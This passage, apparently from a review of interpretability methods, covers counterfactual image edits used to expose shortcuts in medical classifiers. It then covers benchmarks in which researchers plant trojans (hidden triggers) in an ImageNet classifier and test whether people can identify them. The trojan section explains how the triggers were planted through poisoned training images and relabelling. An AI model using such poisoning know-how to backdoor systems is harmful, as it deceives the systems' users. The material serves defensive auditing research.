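|---|---|---|---|
| Fade in 70% of hospital B's marker | 2.1 | 0.7 | No |
| Replace the marker completely | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Cloud the lungs | 2.1 | 2.1 | Yes |

The realism penalty rules out the half-faded marker, and the distance term favours replacing the marker over clouding the lungs, so the counterfactual shows the shortcut. But it shows only the smallest realistic edit, so a weaker shortcut in the same classifier could stay hidden.

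Most methods edit scans with an image generator. An encoder turns the scan into a list of numbers, the program changes some of them, and the generator decodes the result into a new image, the counterfactual. A developer should also decode the unchanged numbers. If a small text marker is missing from that image, the generator lost it, so its absence from the counterfactual is not evidence that the classifier relied on it.

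Ilanchezian and colleagues added noise to a retinal photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise, and then used a diffusion model to remove the noise. At each removal step, the diffusion model pulled the image towards realistic retinas, the classifier's gradient pulled it towards the target class, and a distance term pulled it back towards the original. The gradient of an adversarially robust classifier produces clearer lesions, but such classifiers are less accurate, so the researchers limited the angle between the robust classifier's gradient and an ordinary classifier's gradient.

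Ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick out the edited image from among real ones. They could not tell edited photographs of the retina from real ones, but they identified edited cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Realistic edits are easier for clinicians to interpret, but some of a realistic lesion's appearance could still come from the diffusion model.

### Who chooses the edit?

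An edit guided by the classifier's gradient or measured response can expose a feature that nobody suspected, but someone then has to work out what changed in the image. Alternatively, the developer can specify the edit in advance, such as an enlarged heart, and see how the prediction changes. This can only test for features the developer already suspects, but it gives a number that developers can compare between classifiers.

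An early medical study did neither. It trained a generator on the data alone and only afterwards ran the edited images through the classifier.

### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the hospital

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on X-rays collected in a similar way. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online repository that gathered them from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

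The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other collection, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

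To see what distinguished the two groups of X-rays, the researchers trained a CycleGAN, which consists of two generators and two networks that evaluate their output. One generator makes negative X-rays look positive, and the other does the reverse. The loss also penalizes differences between an original X-ray and the result of passing it through both generators, which discourages unnecessary edits.

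The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed written annotations and laterality markers, which label the patient's left or right side, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. Saliency maps also highlighted the markers and edges, as well as the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

The CycleGAN never received the classifier's output, so its edits show what a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably assigned the edited X-rays to the new class, but that doesn't show which changes mattered. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee therefore tested individual features without a generator. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000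 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative X-ray's odds more, and none lowered the positive one's as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

These are effects on single images, but they directly confirm two of the suspected features. The study also found that the patient's position differed between positive and negative X-rays in both collections. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from a shortcut too, which is a reason to distrust tests at a new hospital.

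### Eyeliner and other attributes

A single counterfactual may combine several changes, and the most striking one can distract from the rest. The StylEx method separates them. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied it to retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs and chest X-rays.

1. Train a classifier, for example to detect low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye.
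2. Train an encoder and a generator on the same photographs. The generator is a version of StyleGAN, whose internal numbers, or style coordinates, tend to control separate visual properties. The loss rewards it for reproducing both the photograph and the classifier's response to it, so subtle signs that the classifier uses are less likely to disappear.
3. Raise and lower one coordinate at a time and measure the effect on the prediction. Over many photographs, count how often the change exceeds 0.15, and keep the coordinates with the highest counts. Discard any coordinate that pushes the prediction up in some photographs and down in others.
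4. Show each remaining coordinate to experts as pairs of images, with the attribute increased in one and decreased in the other.

The panel included clinicians, machine-learning engineers and social scientists. The clinicians described what changed in the images, and the whole panel discussed why the changes might help the classifier. The table gives some of their findings for each of the eight tasks. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

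| Prediction and image type | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, outer eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin, outer eye | 0.79 | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably confounded with sex |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar, outer eye | 0.70 | Thinner grey ring around the cornea | Possibly caused by patient selection |
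| Smoker, retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure, retina | 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Male sex, retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier research, perhaps specific to the data |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Black race, chest X-ray | 0.96 | Lower collarbones | Probably confounded with how the X-ray was taken |

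The known signs are a useful check on StylEx, because they show that it can recover features doctors already use. The classifier for abnormal X-rays also responded to exposure. The paper describes the suspicious X-rays as overexposed in one place and underexposed in others. The panel attributed this to hospitals often X-raying their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which gives images of more variable quality.

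Lang and colleagues stress that StylEx was not designed to establish causes. An edit can show that the prediction rises when eyeliner appears, but not why people with eyeliner had low haemoglobin more often in this collection. The experts could sometimes see that an image had changed but could not describe or explain the change. The method also needs standardised images, because StyleGAN can perform poorly on ordinary photographs of skin, where the background, distance and lighting all vary.

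### An audit of skin-cancer apps

Dermatology is nevertheless where researchers have used counterfactuals on actual products. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a study published in 2023, audited five classifiers that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for consumers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). The others were research models:

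- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose later version had approval for use in Europe (the researchers could not obtain that version);
- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier;
- SIIM-ISIC, which the researchers trained themselves to imitate the winner of a 2020 competition.

The developers of some other prominent systems declined to share their models. All five classifiers performed poorly on DDI, the only one of the three test collections known not to overlap with anyone's training data.

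The researchers trained two generators for each classifier, one on close-up images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and one on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of every original. Comparing these two versions, rather than comparing either with the original, helps exclude changes that the generator makes to every image. The researchers also modified an existing method so that the generators would learn to alter only features that affect the classifier.

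Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of such pairs without knowing which image the classifier considered malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference in their own words. The researchers counted how often each difference occurred and in which direction.

The most common difference between paired images was darker pigment in the lesion, which appeared in most pairs for every classifier. Darker pigment usually counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type that was not in its training data.

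The classifiers' use of the surrounding skin was more troubling. Brown spots there made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others more likely to predict a harmless lesion. In dermatoscope images, hair typically made a harmless prediction more likely. Scanoma once mistook a harmless lesion for melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. A pinker background also affected most of the classifiers, and the dermatologists noted it in 42% of SIIM-ISIC's dermatoscope pairs.

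DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint without a generator, using ordinary software to shift the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as in the counterfactuals. The largest change in any classifier's output was a fall of 0.17, for DeepDerm. A consumer's result might therefore depend on the phone's camera settings or the light in the room.

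This is some of the most direct evidence on deployed classifiers, although it concerns two apps as they were several years ago. Most of the other attributes had no comparable test because no reliable tool could add a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else. The researchers also warn that the frequency of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. The frequency depends on how many photographs the attribute applies to, what the generator tends to produce and what the dermatologists notice.

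A list of attributes may also leave out much of what a classifier uses. An abstract in Stanford's *All Publications* describes research on a related problem, how classifiers infer demographic attributes from medical images. The signals the researchers identified explained about 42% of the performance in dermatology and 15% in radiology.

### Adding a disease on request

Many classifiers look for many conditions in one X-ray. Because sick patients often have several conditions at once, a classifier might learn to raise its scores for all of them when it detects any one. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding one condition at a time to X-ray images. The tool combines RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays, with existing software that edits an image according to a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", and it needed no further training.

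A radiologist and a radiology resident each rated 400 edited X-rays without seeing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped those two conditions. The raters saw no real X-rays for comparison, which Cooke and colleagues acknowledge may have made the realism ratings too high.

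The researchers then edited X-rays with no reported abnormality to add a condition, and ran them through four existing models. All four raised their predictions for conditions the edits were not meant to add. The effect was clearest in ElixrB, a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays, whose predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs (oedema) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when another condition was added. Ark+, another large model, relied least on such shortcuts, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other conditions by 20 to 58 points.

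To repair the problem, Cooke and colleagues trained a new classifier on real X-rays and edited versions of them. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a similar classifier trained only on the real X-rays when both were tested on two collections, one that had supplied the real training images and one that had supplied RoentGen's training images. On two outside collections, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six conditions, though models trained on much more data still did better on those outside collections.

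The new classifier mostly stopped raising unrelated predictions, but when one condition was present, it tended to underestimate the others. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the edited training images, each meant to show a single condition. For a patient with both pneumonia and an enlarged heart, this error could be as harmful as the original one.

### Changing the view of an X-ray

A shortcut can also come from the way hospitals take X-rays. In the PA view, the patient usually stands and the beam enters through the back. In the AP view, it enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) relied on the view. They built training sets with ten levels of bias. At the weakest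 level, 10% of the AP images and 18% of the PA images showed effusion. At the strongest, 0.6% and 81% did.

The generator RadCF turned each test X-ray into the opposite view. The proportion of these edits that changed the classifier's answer rose from 11% at the weakest bias to 47% at the strongest. Slight rotations and changes of colour produced no such trend, so the increase was not due to a general sensitivity to altered images. The AUC on real X-rays ranged only from 0.72 to 0.84 across the ten bias levels. A developer with no unbiased classifier for comparison might not have recognised the lower value as a sign of a shortcut.

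Xing and colleagues then tried three remedies at three levels of bias. One duplicated images with rare combinations of view and diagnosis, another applied ordinary random changes such as cropping, and the third added training images with the view flipped. The first three columns of figures give the change rate (lower is better).

| Training | Weak bias | Medium bias | Strong bias | AUC on real X-rays, strong bias |
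|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 | 0.703 |
| Duplicated rare cases | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary random changes | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 | 0.714 |
| Added counterfactuals | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.712 |

Under the strongest bias, the change rate was 0.115 with counterfactuals, compared with 0.593 for the untreated classifier. The untreated rate varied widely across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.197, but the difference is still large.

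On real X-rays, the benefit is much less clear. The AUC hardly improved, and duplicating rare cases did slightly better. The difference in AUC between AP and PA images fell from 0.084 without treatment to 0.071 after training with counterfactuals, and to 0.030 with duplicated cases. The impressive result is therefore about how the classifier responds to generated images. Xing and colleagues used different versions of RadCF for training and testing, so that the classifier could not pass just by getting used to one generator's edits. But the two versions are closely related and may share some faults.

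### Edits that change several things at once

All these tests depend on knowing what an edit changed. This is particularly difficult because a generator tends to combine features that appeared together in its training images, so editing one feature may change others too.

For example, the raters saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays to which RoentMod had added oedema, which makes sense because heart disease often causes oedema. But for each of the other conditions it added, they also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the X-rays. Suppose a developer adds a lung mass to 100 X-rays and 40 of them also acquire an enlarged heart. A perfect detector of enlarged hearts would respond to those 40, and the developer could mistake this for a shortcut. To allow for this, Cooke and colleagues compared the retrained model's predictions with how often the raters had seen each pair of conditions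 together. The problem can also affect retraining, because if the 40 images are labelled only with the mass, they teach the classifier to ignore an enlarged heart.

In the dermatology audit, "malignant" images often had darker skin around the lesion. The classifiers could be responding to skin tone, dim lighting or both, and the generators could not separate the two effects. DeGrave and colleagues point out that either would be worrying, because cameras tend to reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin.

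#### Modelling the causes

One response is to build the generator around a structural causal model, in which the developer lists the variables that determine an image and draws arrows from causes to effects. RadCF's variables are view, sex, age and effusion. To change the view, the program works backwards from the X-ray and its recorded variables to a noise image, which should contain everything else about the patient. It then changes the view from PA to AP and runs the generator forwards from the same noise.

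The arrows also let the developer choose whether editing one feature changes others. If effusion makes patients too ill to stand, adding effusion may also change the view. The developer can let the view change to see how a sicker patient's X-ray would have looked, or keep it fixed to test whether the classifier recognises effusion itself.

The method works only if its variables include every important cause. Suppose AP images often show breathing tubes, and the variables don't include them. The generator may then add tubes whenever it changes the view to AP, and a classifier that relies on tubes will appear to rely on the view. Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate this assumption and that no one can tell from the images and labels alone whether they do.

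Some of their measurements suggest that the separation is incomplete. The noise should contain no information about the view, but a simple classifier could identify the view from it with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 would be guessing. Flipping the view also seems to disturb the signs of disease. Separate effusion detectors agreed with the original diagnosis in 73% of the flipped X-rays, compared with 83% when RadCF changed the patient's age. The detectors make mistakes, so the difference between these figures is more informative than either one. The untreated classifier's AUC also fell from 0.841 on real X-rays to 0.748 on flipped ones, even at the weakest bias. Damage to the signs of effusion may therefore account for part of every change rate. It could explain why the rate is never zero, but not why it rises so steeply with bias.

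#### Doing without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators at all, because that means explaining one black box with another. Their method takes the material for its edits from scans that the classifier already labels as diseased.

1. For each of these scans, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to report disease when the rest of the scan is masked. A stricter version also requires that masking these pixels removes the diagnosis.
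2. Given a scan that the classifier considers healthy, find the most similar diseased one.
3. Mark a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the position of the pixels found in the diseased one or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move the brightness values inside the rectangle gradually towards those of the diseased pixels until the prediction changes. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

The method changes nothing outside the rectangle until an optional smoothing step at the end, so it can't inadvertently enlarge the heart or darken the skin. It also gives the same result every time.

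Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labeled negative. The stricter version changed the prediction for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs with fairly small changes to the images, and it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model under that limit. When larger changes were allowed, the GAN and the diffusion model succeeded more often on the skin photographs, but they sometimes replaced the lesion entirely. The GAN also made very different scans look similar, which suggests that it had learned one edit that worked on everything.

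Smaller changes to an image are not necessarily easier to understand. A bright rectangle added to a brain scan may change the prediction because it resembles a tumour, or because the classifier reacts to an unnatural patch that no patient's scan would contain. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit should expose sensitivity to unnatural patches too. But a developer would have to repair this fault differently from a shortcut learned from hospital data. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the edited images useful.

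### Deciding what is spurious

Even an edit that changes nothing but one feature shows only that the classifier responds to that feature. Deciding whether it should respond requires medical knowledge, and the answer may depend on how the hospital collected the data.

In the StylEx study, a thicker grey ring around the cornea made the classifier less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. One would expect the opposite, because the ring and high blood sugar both become more common with age. The panel suspected that the pattern came from the source of the photographs, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, which would leave unusually healthy older people in the programme. An engineer would see only a thinner ring in the edited images, and an eye specialist who didn't know about the referrals might mistake the pattern for a discovery.

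Other features fall between core and spurious. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate past sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline uses them to diagnose it. Redness around a lesion can accompany melanoma, but it also occurs around harmless growths that are irritated. A developer who removed every unfamiliar feature might discard useful evidence.

One attribute that raised the prediction of Black race was more prominent bones, which might reflect higher bone density. The panel refused to treat this as a biological difference between races, because nutrition, environment and other social conditions that the dataset did not record could also cause it.

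An unexpected attribute may also be a real sign of disease. In the same collection of eye photographs, paler eyelid margins raised the prediction of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel thought this might reflect disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes, but it also listed make-up, hygiene and irritants as possible causes. The photographs alone can't show which explanation is right, so somebody would have to examine the patients' eyelids.

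## How often do people identify a planted fault from synthetic images?

The medical studies relied on experts to judge whether an explanation made sense, because nobody knew for certain what the classifiers had learned. If researchers plant a fault in a network themselves, they know the right answer and can mark each explanation as right or wrong.

Researchers call a planted fault a trojan and the visual feature that activates it a trigger. Security experts worry most about triggers that people can't see, but Casper and colleagues planted visible ones because they wanted to measure whether synthetic images help people find faults. Like an undiscovered shortcut, a trojan won't show up in test results unless the test photographs contain its trigger.

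### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through the ImageNet training photographs, after tampering with a small share of them. For the patch trojans, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, at a random position in one of every 3,000 photographs and changed the label. For the style trojans, they used an algorithm to repaint one of every 3,000 photographs in the textures of another image. For the natural-object trojans, they changed only the labels, so that a photograph in which a detector found a fork, for instance, was relabeled "cicada". They tuned the detector so that each of these trojans affected about one photograph in 1,500.

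The last column of the table shows how often the trigger produced the intended wrong class in validation photographs.

| Type | Trigger and resulting class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar: vizsla (a dog breed); elephant skin: ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin | 82–100% |
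| Natural object | Fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: cellphone; donut: spoonbill | 31–43% |

Four of the trojans also need a particular kind of photograph. The green star, for example, should make the network label only wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other classes and left those labels unchanged. The tampering lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

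The natural-object trojans are the least reliable but probably the most realistic. Casper and colleagues compare the planted link between forks and cicadas to the link between forks and food that any network trained on ImageNet will learn.

The researchers tested nine methods. They used each method to produce 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Survey participants looked at these ten and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together.

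### How the methods look for a trigger

Trigger reconstruction comes from computer security. Neural Cleanse and its successor TABOR search for a small pattern that turns many different photographs into the target class. They stamp the pattern onto a photograph x like this:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

Δ is the pattern, and m is a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0, the photograph stays as it was. In its basic form, the search looks for the mask and pattern with the lowest average value, over many photographs, of

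L(x′, t) + λ‖m‖₁

L is the loss for the target class t, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, which measures how much of the image the pattern covers. TABOR adds further penalties on the size and strength of the pattern.

The search penalizes size because a picture of the target class would also make the classifier predict that class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a bullfrog covering 40% of the image and a smiley covering 8% both bring the loss for "bullfrog" down to 0.1. If the penalty equals the covered share, the bullfrog's total is 0.5 and the smiley's is 0.18, so the search selects the smiley, which is the trigger. But if a few meaningless speckles covering 2% reduce the loss equally well, their total is 0.12 and the search returns noise.

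Four of the other methods use activation maximisation. Two maximise the target class's score. The other two visualise the ten units in the second-to-last layer that raised this score most when the researchers doubled each unit's response. In each pair, one method uses the Fourier parameterisation and the other uses a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The CPPN methods adjust this network's weights to produce the image, which favours smooth shapes.

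An adversarial patch is a small image that changes the prediction when pasted onto a photograph. The search starts from random pixels, pastes the patch at random positions on different photographs, and adjusts the pixels to make the target class more likely. Unlike class visualisation, this resembles how a patch trojan works, because the patch has to take effect next to an object already in the photograph.

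Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) are patches made by an image generator. The original method changes the generator's internal activations until the patch has the desired effect, which gives one patch per search. Casper and colleagues added a version that retrains the generator so it can produce many different patches quickly.

They also introduced SNAFUE, which replaces the synthetic patches with pieces of real photographs. Casper and colleagues describe the full procedure in an appendix:

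1. Make ten synthetic patches for the target class with the original RFLA method.
2. Run these and 265,457 natural image patches through the network, and record the activations in the second-to-last layer.
3. Keep the 300 natural patches whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch. Leave out any for which the target class is already among the network's ten most likely answers, since these may just be pictures of the target class.
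4. Paste each of the 300 onto 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

People should find natural patches easier to name, but SNAFUE can return only patches that are in its collection. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE's top ten results included the right one for only two of them.

### What people recognised

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type and then over all 12.

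| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA, original | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
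| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single method was the original RFLA, at 47%. Showing people the images from all nine methods raised this only to 49%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

Results varied widely across trojans, which the averages don't show. With the fork, 98 of 100 people chose correctly after seeing the original RFLA patches, but only one did after seeing patches from the retrained generator. With the strawberry, 10 chose correctly with the original patches and 69 with the retrained generator's. For every patch and natural-object trojan, at least one method led at least 69% of people to the right answer, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which method to trust. Showing people images from all the methods together did worse on each of the 12 trojans than the best single method for that trojan.

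With the CPPN, people identified the trojan less often from visualisations of inner units (24%) than from visualisations of the class score (37%). With the Fourier version, they did about as well as guessing in both cases. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually detects a trigger through several units together, and that many of the units they visualised had little to do with the trojan. Neuhaus and colleagues similarly found that, on ImageNet, combinations of units exposed spurious features that single units had missed. Some of the searches for inner units also failed and produced plain grey images, so better software might have narrowed the gap.

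#### What a multiple-choice score means

A score of 47% would mean that about 40% of people recognised the trigger if everyone else guessed at random, but people who can't recognise anything don't guess evenly. TABOR scored highest on style trojans, including 45% for jellybeans, although its images looked essentially like random noise. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to look more like the correct option than the others. Uneven guessing can also lower a score. Nobody identified the jellybeans from the retrained generator's patches, although random guessing would have produced 12 or 13 correct answers.

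The trojan types are also hard to compare because the eight answer options were pictures for patches and styles but words for natural objects. Any recognisable fork matches the word "fork", but a synthetic image could show a green star that looks unlike the one in the picture. This difference may have contributed to the high scores for natural objects.

#### Could software replace the participants?

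Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP. Its average confidence in the correct answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method. This is not quite the same measure as the share of people who answer correctly, but the people did so much better with the useful methods that the researchers recommend human trials for now. They ran this test in 2023, and newer vision models might do better. (A language model can also read the images and write a description, as in DEXTER.)

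#### Saliency maps on the same faults

As a comparison, the researchers tried 16 saliency methods on two networks and 100 photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how closely each method's map correlated with an ideal map that highlighted exactly the pixels of the patch. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how the output changes.

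This supports using synthesis for unknown faults, since the saliency methods had photographs of the trigger and most still did poorly. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because a map with a low correlation might still have led a person to look at the smiley.

#### Detecting a trojan without recognising it

Trigger reconstruction can still succeed at its original task, detecting trojans, despite TABOR's poor result. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, in which teams built software to detect whether a network had a trojan. They call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Detection software can use a reconstruction that no person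 would recognise, because it only has to decide whether the network has a trojan.

Newer methods may produce triggers that are easier to interpret. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search over pixels with a diffusion model. For each pair of classes, it guides the model, as it removes noise, towards an image that makes the target class more likely and the original class less likely. *DISTIL* outputs the suspected trigger and predicts whether the network has a planted one, but a correct prediction doesn't show that a person could identify the trigger.

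### Why nobody found the styles

None of the nine methods exposed the style trojans. Trigger reconstruction likely failed because existing methods assumed the trigger was a fixed pattern somewhere in the image, as Wang, Mei and colleagues explain in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. A style changes the whole photograph, and it changes each one differently. Casper and colleagues let TABOR's pattern cover the entire image, but still used a single pattern for all photographs.

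The patch methods could have produced a patch of jellybean texture, but a patch may not have the same effect as repainting the whole photograph. Also, two of the style trojans worked only on piggy banks or ladles, which the class visualisations did not include.

The failure matters because real shortcuts can also affect the whole image, like the exposure of the X-rays and the pink tint in the skin photographs. The medical studies used methods that edit whole photographs, but the benchmark includes none, so it can't show whether people would have recognised the fault more easily from an edited photograph.

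### The 2024 competition

In September 2023, the researchers opened a six-month competition on the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries. Each team submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers again surveyed 100 people with eight options per question. The score to beat was 49%, the result for all nine methods together.

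A team led by Jieun Yun beat it and set a new record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the other featured entries in order, with Moore and colleagues second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. All four had developed new methods or improved existing ones:

- Yun's team retrained a generator, as in the second RFLA method, but penalised patches that looked like the target class. To choose among the results, they also compared the predictions of the trojaned network with those of a clean one.
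- Moore and colleagues made an adversarial patch that avoided features of the target class, had CLIP describe it, and used the description to redraw the patch with a diffusion model.
- Nicolson produced no images at all, only words.
- Tagade and Rumbelow searched over pixels with a weak image prior and a reward for variety.

Style trojans remained hard to find. Moore and Shriver's *FEUD* lists the caption its method produced for each trojan. The captions for the patches are close (the smiley is described as a yellow object with a face), and three of the four captions for natural objects are right. All four captions for the styles are wrong. The caption for the jaguar style, which produces the class "vizsla", describes a dog standing in grass with a toy, probably because the search returned to the features of the target class despite the penalty.

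#### Four secret trojans

The network also contained four natural-object trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Teams could use any method and had one guess for each trojan, without a list of options. The table shows their guesses, with each trojan's success rate next to its correct answer.

| Method | Spoon (24%), class "lawn mower" | Carrot (32%), class "drum" | Chair (18%), class "coho salmon" | Potted plant (40%), class "punching bag" |
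|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's retrained generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson's text method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's patch and diffusion model | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow's pixel search | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE, used by Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. This is stronger evidence than the surveys in one respect, because hardly anyone would guess by chance that "carrot" was the trigger for the class "drum". But the guessers were researchers, mostly using their own methods, and they knew that each trojan existed and that its trigger was an everyday object. A developer examining an ordinary network doesn't know which of 1,000 classes has a fault, or whether any does.

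One of the wrong answers may still be useful. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so SNAFUE may have found a shortcut that the network learned from ordinary photographs. The competition counted it as a mistake because its answer key listed only the planted faults.

#### Finding the trigger with words

Nicolson's entry is an important comparison, since it found all four secret trojans without synthetic images. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain how it works. They train a linear conversion h from CLIP's embeddings to the activations in the second-to-last layer of the suspect network. Because CLIP places texts and images in the same space, the conversion also works for words. The network's sensitivity to a word c is then

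S = w · h(T(c))

where T(c) is CLIP's embedding of the word and w is the list of weights that turns the activations into the class score.

Suppose the layer has two units and the converted vector for "fork" is (0, 2). In a clean network, the weights for "cicada" are (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 0. In the trojaned network, the weights are (1, 3), so the sensitivity is 6. The competition entry took a list of words that a language model had written for the ImageNet classes and ranked them by this difference. Training the conversion requires photographs, but testing a new word afterward takes almost no time.

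A reconstruction can show a feature that a word list misses because nobody thought to include it or because it has no name. For common objects like a spoon or a chair, though, synthetic images had no clear advantage.

Comparing the network with a clean one also makes the task easier. Both teams that guessed all four secret trojans used this comparison in their methods. If a network learned its shortcut from the original training data, there may be no clean version to compare it with.

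### Are natural faults harder to find?

Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging, because planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between trigger and response. But in their results, people found the natural-object triggers far more often than the style triggers, even though the object triggers changed the prediction much less reliably. How well a method can depict the trigger seems to matter at least as much as the trigger's effect on the network.

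A trojan can also have less effect on the class score than the ordinary features of its class. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to bring out the strongest natural features and hide the trojan, so they changed the objective. A natural shortcut that contributes most of a class score might therefore be easier to expose than some of these trojans, but a minor shortcut could stay hidden.

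The survey didn't test whether people would recognise the fault as a fault, because participants only had to say which option the images resembled. A fork among the images for "cicada" is obviously out of place, but flowers in an image for "butterfly" look normal, so a viewer may not realise that the network depends on them.

The results also come from one network and 12 triggers. For the original RFLA method, the share of correct answers ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the trojan. With another dozen triggers of the same three types, its average could easily have been 7 points higher or lower, enough to change the ranking of the best methods.

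Li and colleagues tested their agent SAIA on 130 models they built with a much wider range of faults, covering 18 types of attribute. Some of these faults contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when men wear the apron. SAIA described such faults less accurately, probably because its language model was biased toward the usual pattern. But nobody looks at reconstructions in this test, so it can't replace the surveys.

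#### A fault that comes from the data

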